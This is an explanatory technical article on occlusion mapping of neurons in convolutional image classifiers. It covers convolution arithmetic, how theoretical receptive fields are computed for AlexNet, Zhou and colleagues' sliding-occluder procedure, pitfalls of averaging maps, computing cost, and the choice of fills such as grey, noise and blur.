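# Mapping what activates a neuron in a convolutional network by occluding and perturbing images

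## Neurons, feature maps and receptive fields

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that analyses an image by passing it through a series of layers, each of which applies small filters at every position of the layer below. Its most common use is classification, in which it takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each of perhaps a thousand categories. To do this, it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. The value a neuron takes for a given image is its activation. These networks remain central to computer vision alongside the newer vision transformers, according to the chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

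Filters are learned in training, so nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron deep in the network will respond to. Researchers have to find out afterwards, and one of the simplest ways is occlusion, which means covering part of an image and recording how the neuron's activation changes. If the activation drops sharply whenever a grey square hides a dog's nose, the neuron depended on something at or near the nose. Occlusion requires only running the network and reading the neuron's value, so *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) classes it under "input modification", a group of methods that treat everything below the layer of interest as a black box.

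### From pixels to an activation

A greyscale image enters the network as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. A filter, or kernel, is a much smaller grid of weights. In convolution, the network lays the kernel over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products, then moves the kernel along and repeats. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* gives an example with a 3×3 input holding the numbers 0 to 8 and a 2×2 kernel with the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3. At the top left the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19, and the other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. The four results form a 2×2 grid called the feature map.

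A second example from the same chapter shows how such arithmetic can detect a pattern. The input is a row of eight pixels: two white (1), four black (0), two white. A kernel with the weights 1 and −1 subtracts each pixel from the one to its left, and the output is 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0. It is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. The example uses hand-picked weights, whereas a network learns its weights in training, and in deep layers they are rarely so easy to interpret.

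After the convolution, most networks apply the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and only the white-to-black edge still produces a nonzero value. Occlusion cannot lower an activation that is already zero, so an experimenter who wants to measure drops has to start from images that activate the neuron.

Many layers then pool their values. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. If the windows are three values wide and move two values at a time, the row above shrinks to 1, 0, 0, which still shows an edge near the left end but no longer gives its exact position. This step size is called the stride. Convolutions also have a stride, and a stride above 1 makes the output grid smaller than the input grid.

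Real layers are deeper than this row suggests. A colour image has three planes, and each first-layer kernel has weights for all three. A layer also has many kernels, each of which produces its own feature map, and every kernel in the next convolutional layer usually spans all of those maps. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures the result as a cube of numbers: two axes give the position in the image, the remaining axis gives the channel, and each cell is one activation. A channel is thus all the neurons that apply the same filter at different positions, and a neuron is one channel read at one position. For a convolutional layer with ReLU, its activation is

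activation = max(0, bias + sum of weight × input),

where the sum runs over the kernel's window in every channel below, and the bias is one further learned number.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" and "filter" interchangeably, and many papers write "unit" for either a single neuron or a whole channel. The difference matters for occlusion. If a patch hides one of two dogs in an image, a neuron positioned over that dog may stop responding, while the channel's total activation drops only partly because the same filter still responds to the other dog.

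### The theoretical receptive field

A neuron in the first layer connects directly to the few pixels under its kernel. A neuron in the second layer takes input from several first-layer neurons, each with its own small window, so it depends on a wider patch of the image. In the textbook's example, one output of two stacked 2×2 convolutions depends on all nine pixels of the 3×3 input. A neuron's theoretical receptive field is the set of input pixels that could affect it, and its size can be computed from the architecture alone.

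Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule. Starting from a single pixel, each layer adds

(kernel − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

to the width of the field. The kernel counts minus one because a window k positions wide reaches k − 1 positions beyond the first. The product of strides converts those positions into pixels: if earlier layers have already stepped by 4 and then by 2, neighbouring positions in the current grid lie 8 pixels apart in the image. Written out for a network with L layers, kernels k and strides s, the width is

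r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁, summed over l = 1 to L.

An operation that works on one position at a time, such as ReLU, has a kernel size of 1 and does not enlarge the receptive field. Where layers branch and rejoin, as in the later ResNet and Inception designs, the path with the largest receptive field determines the overall size, provided that the paths' receptive fields have the same centre.

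The standard example is AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues used it to achieve an error rate of 16.4% on the 2012 ImageNet benchmark, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up. It has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), three of which are followed by a pooling layer, and then three fully connected layers that combine the results.

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field (pixels) | Feature map |
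|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 55×55 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 | 27×27 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 | 27×27 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 | 13×13 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 | 13×13 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 | 13×13 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 | 13×13 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 | 6×6 |

Strides account for most of the receptive field's growth. The 11-pixel kernel of conv1 adds only 10 pixels, while the 3-pixel kernel of conv3 adds 32, because by then one step in the grid spans 16 pixels. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) changed AlexNet's first layer to a 7-pixel kernel with a stride of 2, which by the same rule reduces the receptive field after the first pooling layer from 19 pixels to 11.

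Araujo and his co-authors also give the recursion in reverse, from the chosen neuron down to the image. The width at a layer's input is the width at its output times the stride, plus the kernel size minus the stride. One pool5 neuron depends on a width of 3 positions in conv5, 5 in conv4, 7 in conv3, 9 in pool2, 19 in conv2, 23 in pool1 and 47 in conv1, and therefore on 195 pixels of the image, which matches the table.

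The window's location follows from the strides and the padding, the border of zeros that many layers add around their input so that the grid does not shrink. In the paper's AlexNet, neighbouring pool5 neurons have 195-pixel-wide windows spaced 32 pixels apart, so each window overlaps the next by 163 pixels. The top-left neuron's window extends 64 pixels into the padding above and to the left of the picture, so only 131 of its 195 pixels in each direction are image.

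Papers use the terms "receptive field" and "effective receptive field" inconsistently. In *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields*, Le and Borji (2017) use "receptive field" for the filter's window on the layer immediately below and "effective receptive field" for the region traced back to the image. Most later work instead uses "effective receptive field" for a region measured with gradients.

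### Why the size says little about what a neuron uses

Changing the image outside a neuron's theoretical receptive field cannot alter the neuron's activation. This provides a useful check on an occlusion experiment, because if covering a pixel outside the field changes the activation, the code contains a mistake. The theoretical field gives very little guidance about how much the pixels inside it affect the activation.

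The size of a neuron's theoretical receptive field does not depend on what the network has learned. In AlexNet, every neuron in all 256 channels of pool5 has a theoretical field of 195 pixels, the same as before training, when the weights were random. The size would be the same even if one channel learned to respond to small round spots and another to whole beds.

A theoretical receptive field 195 pixels square covers about three quarters of the area of a 224-pixel image. In later networks, the field can be larger than the whole image. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, calculate 427 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,451 for ResNet-152, both of which take 224-pixel images. (Araujo and his co-authors give 483 and 1,507, because software libraries build these networks slightly differently.) For a neuron in the last convolutional layers of such a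 network, the theoretical field therefore can't show which part of the image affects the neuron. Kim and colleagues describe it as a theoretical maximum, far from how the network behaves in practice.

Pixels within a neuron's receptive field do not all influence it equally. Two stacked convolutions with kernels of width 3 and a stride of 1 give a field five pixels across. The outermost pixels can each reach the neuron by one route, their inner neighbours by two, and the central pixel by three. The imbalance grows over many layers, and the centre tends to dominate. Some architectures skip inputs entirely, because a layer whose stride is larger than its kernel steps over part of the grid beneath it.

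Which pixels affect a neuron's activation also depends on the image. A weight near zero blocks a path through the network for every image, but the paths that ReLU and max pooling block vary with the image. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest value in each window. Two images can therefore produce the same activation in a neuron through different pixels. The architecture alone doesn't determine which pixels these are, so they have to be found by measurement.

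### Where, what and which

When a neuron activates strongly on a photograph, a visualisation might help us find which part of the photograph activates it, what pattern it responds to, or which images contain that pattern. People often confuse these questions, and answering one can leave the others open.

Occlusion shows which part of an image activates a neuron. It is a form of what *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) calls attribution, the study of which part of an example is responsible for a network's activity. However, the location does not always show which feature the network responded to. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that estimates age from faces. The attribution maps for three people of different ages all highlight the eyes. According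 to the paper's further analysis, the network had put one person in the 3–7 bracket because of large irises and round eyes, and another in the over-60s because of heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs. This example concerns the network's final output, but the same problem arises for a single neuron, because a patch of image has a colour, a texture and a shape, and a map of the patch does not separate them.

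To learn what pattern a neuron responds to, researchers can synthesise an image that activates it as strongly as possible. Because this image isn't based on a particular photograph, it helps to separate the cause of the activation from things that merely accompany it in ordinary pictures. However, Achtibat and colleagues object that such an image doesn't indicate whether the network used the pattern in any specific case.

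To find which images contain the pattern, the experimenter can run a large dataset through the network and rank the images by activation, without synthesis or occlusion. The top images are real and usually varied. Olah and his co-authors count that variety as an advantage over synthesis, along with the chance to inspect moderate activations as well as extreme ones. It can still be hard to see what the top images have in common. Zeiler and Fergus describe a fifth-layer channel whose top image patches seemed to share almost nothing until projecting the activations back to the pixels highlighted the grass in the background.

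In practice, the three kinds of evidence are used together. An occlusion map shows which part of one image affects the neuron's activation. By comparing maps across many of the images that activate the neuron most strongly, a person can guess what pattern it responds to. This guess is the person's interpretation and needs to be tested separately.

### From nerve cells to occluded photographs

The term "receptive field" comes from neurophysiology. Lindeberg (2013), in *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, traces it to Sherrington, who used it for the area of the body surface where a stimulus could cause a reflex. Hartline applied it to vision, using it for the area of the retina that must receive light for a particular nerve fibre to fire. Kuffler then found concentric "on" and "off" zones inside these areas, and Hubel and Wiesel, recording from the visual cortex, found cells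 tuned to the orientation of a bar or an edge. Their work influenced Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980, a hierarchy of local detectors repeated across the image, and LeCun and colleagues later trained networks of that general form end to end.

Sherrington and Hartline defined the receptive field by experiment, as the area where a stimulus affects the response. When computer scientists borrowed the term, they could define the field from a neuron's connections, without presenting a stimulus, because a network's wiring is fully known. Occlusion returns to the earlier, experimental definition.

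Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion mapping for convolutional networks in 2013. They wanted to know whether a classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings, so they moved a grey square across the image and monitored the probability of the correct class. They also recorded the activation of the fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. They summed this activation over all positions in the channel's feature map, so it describes the channel and not a single neuron.

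A year later, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used the idea to estimate receptive fields in *Object detectors emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They expected a measured field to be better localised than the theoretical one and more representative of the information a unit captures. They replaced the grey square with small patches of random pixels, repeated the procedure on the images that activated a unit most, centred each resulting map on the position where the activation had peaked, and averaged the maps.

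## Mapping a neuron's receptive field with a sliding occluder

In occlusion mapping, we cover a patch of an image and record the activation, then repeat this simple step thousands of times. Most of the decisions that affect the result are about which activation to record, which images to use, and how to combine the many maps into one.

### Choosing what to record

The narrowest choice is to measure a single neuron. The experimenter runs the uncovered image through the network, finds the position where the channel is most active, and then reads the channel only at that position. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023) takes this approach in a master's thesis that adapts the procedure of Zhou and colleagues. A single neuron has a known theoretical receptive field, so the experimenter can check that patches outside it have no effect. The map leaves out whatever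 the same filter detects elsewhere in the image.

The alternative is to summarise the whole channel by its sum, mean or maximum. Suppose a photograph shows two lamps and the channel responds to both. The neuron over the left lamp has an activation of 10, the neuron over the right lamp has 9, and the rest of the channel is at zero. When a patch hides the left lamp, the activation of the neuron over it falls from 10 to 0 and the channel's sum falls from 19 to 9. The channel's maximum falls only from 10 to 9, because the neuron over the right lamp is still at 9. On a map of the maximum, the lamp that activates the channel most would therefore look almost irrelevant. The worked example in DNNBrain's *Occluder Map*, a documentation page for a Python library, uses the maximum for channel 122 of AlexNet's conv5, so its maps can have this problem whenever an image contains the pattern twice.

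The sum has a different weakness because it mixes the strength of a response with its extent. A hundred positions with an activation of 0.1 count as much as one position with an activation of 10, so a faint response to a large lawn can outweigh a strong response to a small ball. The mean is the sum divided by a fixed number of positions (169 in conv5), so its map has the same shape. Neither the sum nor the mean corresponds to a single position in the image, so the map can't be checked against a single theoretical field, and there is no position to centre it on later.

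The experimenter can read the neuron before or after ReLU. For example, a neuron might have a value of 4 on the uncovered image, −1 with one patch and −9 with another. After ReLU, both negative values become 0, so both patches appear to cause a drop of 4. Reading before ReLU preserves the difference, though later layers never receive it. Fu read the values before ReLU, which also made it possible to study the images that drive a neuron furthest below zero. Nguyễn and Lambert (2022), master's students at Sorbonne Université, used the values after ReLU in their reimplementation of Zhou's method.

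Pooling can hide changes too. A pool5 neuron in AlexNet outputs the largest of nine conv5 activations. If a patch suppresses the largest, the second largest replaces it, and the recorded drop is only the difference between the two.

The change in activation can be measured in raw or relative terms. Falls from 10 to 8 and from 2 to 0 are both raw changes of 2, but the neuron loses 20% of its activation in the first case and all of it in the second. Raw changes give more weight to the images that activate the neuron most, while relative changes weight all images equally but become unstable when the starting activation is close to zero.

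### A channel and the classifier can depend on different regions

The grey-square experiment of Zeiler and Fergus shows why a map of one channel does not explain the network's answer. For three photographs, they compared the map of the strongest fifth-layer channel with the map of the correct class's probability.

In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered both the channel's activation and the probability of "pomeranian". With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the classifier's most probable label became "tennis ball".

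In the other two photographs, the strongest channel and the classifier depended on different regions. In a picture of a car, the channel depended on the text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the channel depended on faces and the classifier on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps, so the strongest one does not necessarily determine the label. We can't tell from three chosen photographs how often this happens, but they are enough to rule out reading a channel's map as a map of the classifier's decision.

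Zeiler and Fergus also used the channel's map to check pictures they had made by projecting activations back to the pixels. The activation dropped strongly when the square covered the region that appeared in the projected picture, which was independent evidence for the projection.

Zeiler and Fergus also recorded a whole layer at once. They took five frontal photographs of dogs, covered the same part of the face in each, and noted which values in the layer rose and which fell. If hiding the left eye changes the same features in the same direction for every dog, the network treats left eyes as equivalent in some sense. They scored how much the changes disagreed across dogs, so a lower score means more consistency. The fifth layer scored 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random parts of the dog. In the seventh layer, the three face parts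 scored about 0.069 and random parts 0.073, a difference well within the spread of the measurements. The fifth-layer result suggests that the direction of a change carries information that is lost if an experimenter records only its size.

### Choosing the images

Neurophysiologists usually begin by moving a simple shape, such as a bar of light, until a cell responds. Fu tested whether this works in a network by showing AlexNet's units 33,984 black and white bars of different lengths, widths, orientations and positions. For most units, the best bar produced less than half the average activation of the ten best photographs, and for many units no bar produced a positive value. Unit 50 of conv3, for example, responds to a magenta spot near the centre of its field. Mapping with black and white bars placed the field to one side, while mapping with coloured bars located it correctly. Deep in the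 network, it is therefore better to start from photographs that already activate the unit and remove parts of them.

Zhou and colleagues ranked about 200,000 photographs by how strongly each activated a given neuron. Roughly half were ImageNet test images, which mostly show single objects, and half came from SUN, a database of scenes. They studied two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained to recognise 1,000 categories of object (ImageNet-CNN) and one trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores (Places-CNN).

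The mix of images mattered. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 images that produced the most total activation in each layer and counted how many came from ImageNet. In pool2, 55% of the top images for ImageNet-CNN and 47% of those for Places-CNN came from ImageNet. In fc7, the second fully connected layer, the shares were 78% and 24%. If they had used only object photographs, they would have missed much of what activates the later layers of Places-CNN, and the maps would not have revealed the omission.

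Ranking also requires a rule for images in which the same channel is active at several positions. Fu kept only the strongest position in each image, so the top 100 patches for a unit came from 100 different photographs. The thesis ranked 50,000 photographs and took the top and bottom 100.

The number of top images to use is a matter of judgement. Zhou and colleagues specify only the "top K images", though their diagram of the method shows ten, and Nguyễn and Lambert also used ten. Using few images takes little computation, but with ten, three unusual ones can noticeably change the average. Using more adds images that activate the unit less and may do so for other reasons.

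### From one image to a receptive field

After choosing a unit and its images, Zhou and colleagues made many copies of each image and placed one occluder, an 11×11 patch of random pixels, in each copy. They moved the patch in steps of 3 pixels. On an image 227 pixels wide, the patch fits in (227 − 11)/3 + 1 = 73 positions along each side, or 5,329 in all, which matches the paper's figure of about 5,000 copies per image.

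The discrepancy map records the result for each position. If a(x) is the activation on the uncovered image x, and xₚ is the same image with the occluder centred on pixel p, then

D(p) = a(x) − a(xₚ).

A large positive value means the activation fell sharply when the patch covered that spot. Zhou and colleagues say they recorded "the change in activation", but not whether they kept its sign.

Neighbouring patches overlap, so the experimenter must decide which pixels to credit for a change in the neuron's response. Fu (2022), the code behind the thesis, at first added each change to every pixel under the patch. Wyeth Bair, Fu's supervisor, pointed out that this blurs the map, just as smoothing with a patch-sized kernel would. From August 2022 the code credited only the pixel at the patch's centre. Crediting every pixel under the patch also favours the middle of the image unless the experimenter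 corrects for it. With Zhou's settings, between 9 and 16 patches cover an interior pixel, while only one covers the top left pixel.

The pattern that activates a unit appears in a different place in each photograph, so Zhou and colleagues centred each map on the most active neuron before averaging. In AlexNet's pool5, for example, the neuron in column i of the grid, counting from zero, looks at a window centred on pixel column 33 + 32i, and the same formula gives the row. If cₖ is that centre for image k, and u is a displacement from the centre, the estimated receptive field is

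R(u) = (1/K) × Σ Dₖ(cₖ + u), summed over k = 1 to K.

To illustrate each step, this example uses images one row high, with seven possible positions for the occluder. On image A, the neuron at position 3 has an activation of 10. On image B, the channel peaks at position 5, where the neuron has an activation of 5.

| Position of occluder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
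| A: activation | 10 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A: drop | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: activation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B: drop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Re-centring shifts A's map so that position 3 becomes zero, and B's map so that position 5 becomes zero.

| Displacement from neuron | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drop | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| B: drop | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
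| Average | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | −0.5 |

The average peaks at the centre and is higher on the right than on the left. Without re-centring, the average over positions 1 to 7 would be 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 1.5 and −0.5, a lower, wider hump that matches neither image. With relative changes instead of raw ones, the re-centred average would be 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.45 and −0.1. Image B would then count as much as image A, and the right side of the field would look slightly more important.

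### How large the measured fields are

Zhou and colleagues applied the procedure to four layers of both networks and compared the measured widths with the theoretical ones. They treated every field as a square and gave the length of its side in pixels.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Measured, Places-CNN | Measured, ImageNet-CNN | Places-CNN, share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
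| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% |

Between pool1 and pool5, the theoretical width grows by 176 pixels, but the measured width grows by only about 54. In pool5 of Places-CNN, the measured square covers about 14% of the area of the theoretical one. The figures after the ± appear to give the spread across units. If so, the spread in pool5 is about 20 pixels, even though all 256 channels have the same theoretical field. The two networks have nearly identical average widths, although they learned different tasks.

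*Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017), a paper on object detection, found the same trend in VGG16, a deeper network with small kernels. Its maps for individual neurons in the layer conv4_3 highlighted car roofs, lane markings and roadside shrubs. Averaged over all the neurons in a layer, the re-centred maps formed a smooth two-dimensional bell shape, and the ratio of measured to theoretical width fell in later layers. In conv4_3, the measured width was around 54 pixels, compared with a theoretical width of 92. The average shows a layer's typical field, so the fields of individual neurons may not be bell-shaped.

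Measuring a field's width in pixels requires a rule for where the field ends, and Zhou and colleagues do not state theirs. Because the maps fade gradually, the width depends on this rule. In the small example above, the field is two positions wide if it includes everything at or above half the peak, and three if it includes everything above a fifth of the peak. The effect is larger for a bell-shaped map. If 72 pixels were the width at half the maximum, the same map would be 131 pixels wide at a tenth of the maximum. Both widths are well below 195 pixels, so the conclusion that measured fields are much smaller than theoretical ones still holds, but the exact percentages depend on the unstated rule.

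*Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016), which compared a network with human brain activity, also used the procedure and cut its pictures off at 50% of their maximum. These pictures were for particular images and combined a neuron's receptive field with its channel's feature map, so the 50% rule does not establish where the receptive field itself ends. Fu reported the radii that contain 10%, 50% and 90% of a map's total instead of a single edge. Another method in the thesis fits a two-dimensional bell curve to the map and accepts the fit only if it explains more than 70% of the variation.

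The patch size also affects the measured widths. Zhou's 11-pixel patch is more than half as wide as a pool1 field and about a seventeenth as wide as a pool5 field, so the measurements are much coarser relative to the field in pool1. Fu scaled the patch to a tenth of the theoretical width in every layer.

The averaged field can also be wider than the pattern that activates the neuron. Re-centring aligns the maps on the neuron's position, but the pattern can sit slightly left of that position in one image and slightly right in another. A pattern 40 pixels wide that shifts by up to 15 pixels either way would produce an averaged field up to 70 pixels wide. Estimating the pattern's size therefore requires the maps of single images.

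### Computing cost

Each occluded copy needs its own forward pass, meaning one run of the image through the network. For K images of width W, a patch of width w and a step of s pixels, the number of passes is

K × ((W − w)/s + 1)².

With Zhou's patch size and step size, mapping one unit on ten images takes 53,290 passes through the network. Mapping all 256 units of pool5 takes up to 13.6 million passes, or nearly four hours on a computer that processes a thousand images a second. Ranking the 200,000 images takes additional time, but one run covers every unit. Even so, Nguyễn and Lambert found their ranking program slow enough that they published its output along with their code.

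Step size has the most influence on the number of passes, because halving it roughly quadruples the count. DNNBrain's example uses the same 11-pixel patch with a step of 2 instead of 3, which raises the count on a 227-pixel image from 5,329 to 11,881.

Several shortcuts reduce computation without reducing accuracy. The experimenter can skip every patch outside the neuron's theoretical field. A pool1 neuron has a field 19 pixels wide, and at most 100 of Zhou's 5,329 patches overlap it. The experimenter can also run the network only up to the chosen layer. Each pass gives the activation of every unit in that layer, so units that share a top image can use the same occluded copies.

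Fu's code uses the first two of these savings and also takes larger steps in layers with larger fields. A conv5 neuron in AlexNet has a theoretical field of 163 pixels, which gives a patch of 16 pixels, a step of 8 and 361 copies per image. A hundred images then need 36,100 passes, compared with 532,900 on Zhou's grid, but the map has far fewer points. Fu still lists the amount of computation as a disadvantage of the method, since a gradient-based map of the same image needs one forward and one backward pass.

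DNNBrain and code by Nguyễn and Lambert implement the sliding occluder in Python. The FeatureVis library, introduced in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, runs in MATLAB and lets the user set the patch size and step separately for height and width.

*Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) applied the procedure to a model that links images to activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Its occluder is strongest at the centre and fades out over a window 25 pixels wide, which moves in steps of 2 pixels. The paper measures how similar the model's image features are before and after occlusion, rather than the change in one neuron's response. It assigns each change to the pixels in the window with the same weighting as the occluder, so the centre gets the most. It then averages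 five repetitions and rescales the map to range from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes maps easy to compare by eye but removes the size of the effect, so a region that barely matters in one map can look as bright as a region that matters a great deal in another.

### Where the averaged map misleads

Suppose all the top images for a unit show dogs on lawns. Occlusion can tell which one the unit depends on, because the dog and the grass occupy different pixels. If covering the grass lowers the activation and covering the dog does not, the unit depends on the grass. The method fails when the confounded properties share the same pixels, as brown fur and dog shape do if every top image shows a brown dog. The maps will still look sharp and agree from image to image, so the experimenter cannot detect the error from them. Detecting it requires other images, such as brown objects that are not dogs, or white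 dogs.

If a neuron responds to several unrelated patterns, its averaged occlusion map may match none of them. Suppose half of a neuron's top images activate it through a pattern to the left of its centre and half through a different pattern to the right, and covering the pattern in any one image lowers the activation by 8. The averaged map shows two spots with a value of 4 each, which suggests that the neuron depends moderately on both sides. A neuron that needed both parts at once, such as the two eyes of a face, would lose activation on every image when the patch covered either part. Its averaged map would have the same two spots, but they would be stronger, and both would appear in each single map. It is therefore better to inspect the single maps before averaging and, if they differ, to sort them into groups and average each group separately.

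Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence of how common units with several preferences might be. They asked crowd workers to name what each unit's top images had in common and to mark the images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a label that fitted more than 75% of their images. Some of the remaining units may have had several preferences, but a poorly chosen label would also lower the share of images that fit.

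Summarising a map by its centre also works poorly when the field splits into separate islands. The centre of mass of two islands can fall in the empty gap between them, and a fitted bell curve or a search for the highest point usually finds only one. A report that gives only a centre and a width would hide the split. Fu often found split fields, and suspected that the mapping methods themselves caused some of the splitting.

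A map can also be blank in regions that the neuron uses. If either of two wheels is enough to keep the neuron active, covering one with a small patch barely lowers the activation because the other is still visible. A strongly activated neuron whose map is weak everywhere is a sign of this redundancy. A larger occluder or a search over combinations of regions may reveal the dependence.

Image borders also distort the average. In AlexNet's pool5, with a 227-pixel image, only 4 of the 36 neurons in each feature map have a theoretical field that lies wholly inside the image. When a top image activates one of the other 32, part of the re-centred map has no data. Fu's code keeps such maps aligned by placing the available part in its correct position within a full-sized frame. Treating the missing part as zero makes the average fade too quickly on that side. Dividing the sum at each displacement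 by the number of images that have data there avoids this. In the last layers of ResNet18, the theoretical field is larger than the image, so no neuron has a complete map, and Fu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the results there.

Covering part of an image sometimes raises the activation, as it did in the small example when the patch covered the last position of image B. The patch may have hidden something that was suppressing the neuron. For instance, unit 2 in AlexNet's conv2 responds to a bright spot on the left of its field, but bright spots in the middle suppress it, so covering one of those should increase its activation. Or the patch itself may contain something the neuron responds to.

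Averaging signed changes across images can hide regions that affect a neuron. If covering a spot raises the activation by 4 in one image and lowers it by 4 in another, the average is zero, even though the spot mattered both times. Fu therefore recorded only the size of each change. This prevents the cancellation, but the resulting maps don't distinguish regions that excite the neuron from regions that suppress it, as Fu confirmed by comparing them with gradient-based maps that do. Averaging the drops and rises separately would avoid both problems without extra computation.

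Even when the sign is kept, a drop in activation can be ambiguous. Fu notes that the patch may have hidden an important feature, or it may have put noise where the neuron prefers a blank surface. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to repeat the measurement with something other than noise in the patch.

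## Choosing the occluder and its fill

An occluder takes content out of an image and puts other content in. Let m be a mask that equals 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let f be an image that supplies the fill. Multiplying pixel by pixel, the occluded image is

x′ = x × (1 − m) + f × m.

No choice of f amounts to an empty space, because a convolutional network needs a number for every pixel.

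The row of eight pixels from the first section shows how a fill can create a response. For the row 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, the edge filter gave 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 after ReLU. Suppose a grey patch with the value 0.5 covers the two middle black pixels, where there is no edge. The row becomes 1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1, 1, and the output becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.5, 0, 0. The fifth neuron now responds to the right edge of the patch. A black patch in the same place would have changed nothing, but on a white surface it would have produced a response of 1.

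### Single colours, noise and local averages

Grey is the traditional fill. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) note in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* that, for networks trained on ImageNet, it is usually the average colour of the training images, which preprocessing converts to zero. A zero adds nothing to the first layer's weighted sums, but Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that values near zero are not neutral if the network adds bias terms or if the mask covers only part of the input. Grey also hides nothing that was already grey, so a grey patch on a road may barely lower the activation of a neuron that responds to tarmac.

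Black is just as simple a fill and creates stronger edges in most photographs. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew the same stripes over the objects in 80 photographs in black, a colour from the object or a colour from the scene. The older convolutional networks they tested (ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet) made the most errors with black stripes and the fewest with scene colours. The 165 human participants showed the opposite pattern, scoring 87.4% with black and 85.5% with scene colours. Experimenters may therefore misjudge by eye how much an occluder will disturb the network.

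King and colleagues also used a gradient-based attribution method to find the most important fifth of each image for ResNet-101, with and without stripes. In an early layer, about 51% of that area stayed the same with black stripes and 53% with stripes in scene colours. In the final layer, the figures were 58% and 70%. The choice of colour mattered more in the final layer, though the comparison used only 18 images.

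Zhou and colleagues filled their patches with random pixels instead. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that these networks are very sensitive to edges, and that random values make the patch less likely to introduce a feature by accident. But noise disturbs neurons that prefer blank surfaces, as Fu noted, and because it is itself a texture, it may also excite a neuron that responds to gravel or foliage. Noise also adds scatter to the map, which the experimenter can reduce by averaging over several random patterns at each position.

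Filling the patch with a local average colour produces weaker edges because the patch blends in better with that part of the image. The average can cover the pixels under the patch or those around it. Averaging the pixels under the patch keeps the hidden region's colour, so a neuron that responds to orange may stay active when an orange fruit becomes an orange square. Averaging the surrounding pixels removes that colour unless the surroundings share it. Both methods erase texture, which could make a neuron that responds to smooth surfaces more active.

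### Blur and soft edges

Blurring the region under the patch preserves its colours and rough layout while removing fine detail. It can test whether a neuron needs the detail, but not whether the neuron needs the region. Jain and colleagues could still roughly identify the contents of photographs they had completely blurred. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the whole of 2,000 correctly classified images, the network still gave the right class an average probability of 0.32. A neuron that responds only to a large area of colour could have a blank map under blur because the colour remains.

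Agarwal and Nguyen also measured how much evidence remains after different fills. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs along the birds' outlines, filled the holes in four ways and used a classifier to predict the species.

| Fill | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original image) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting by a generative model | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

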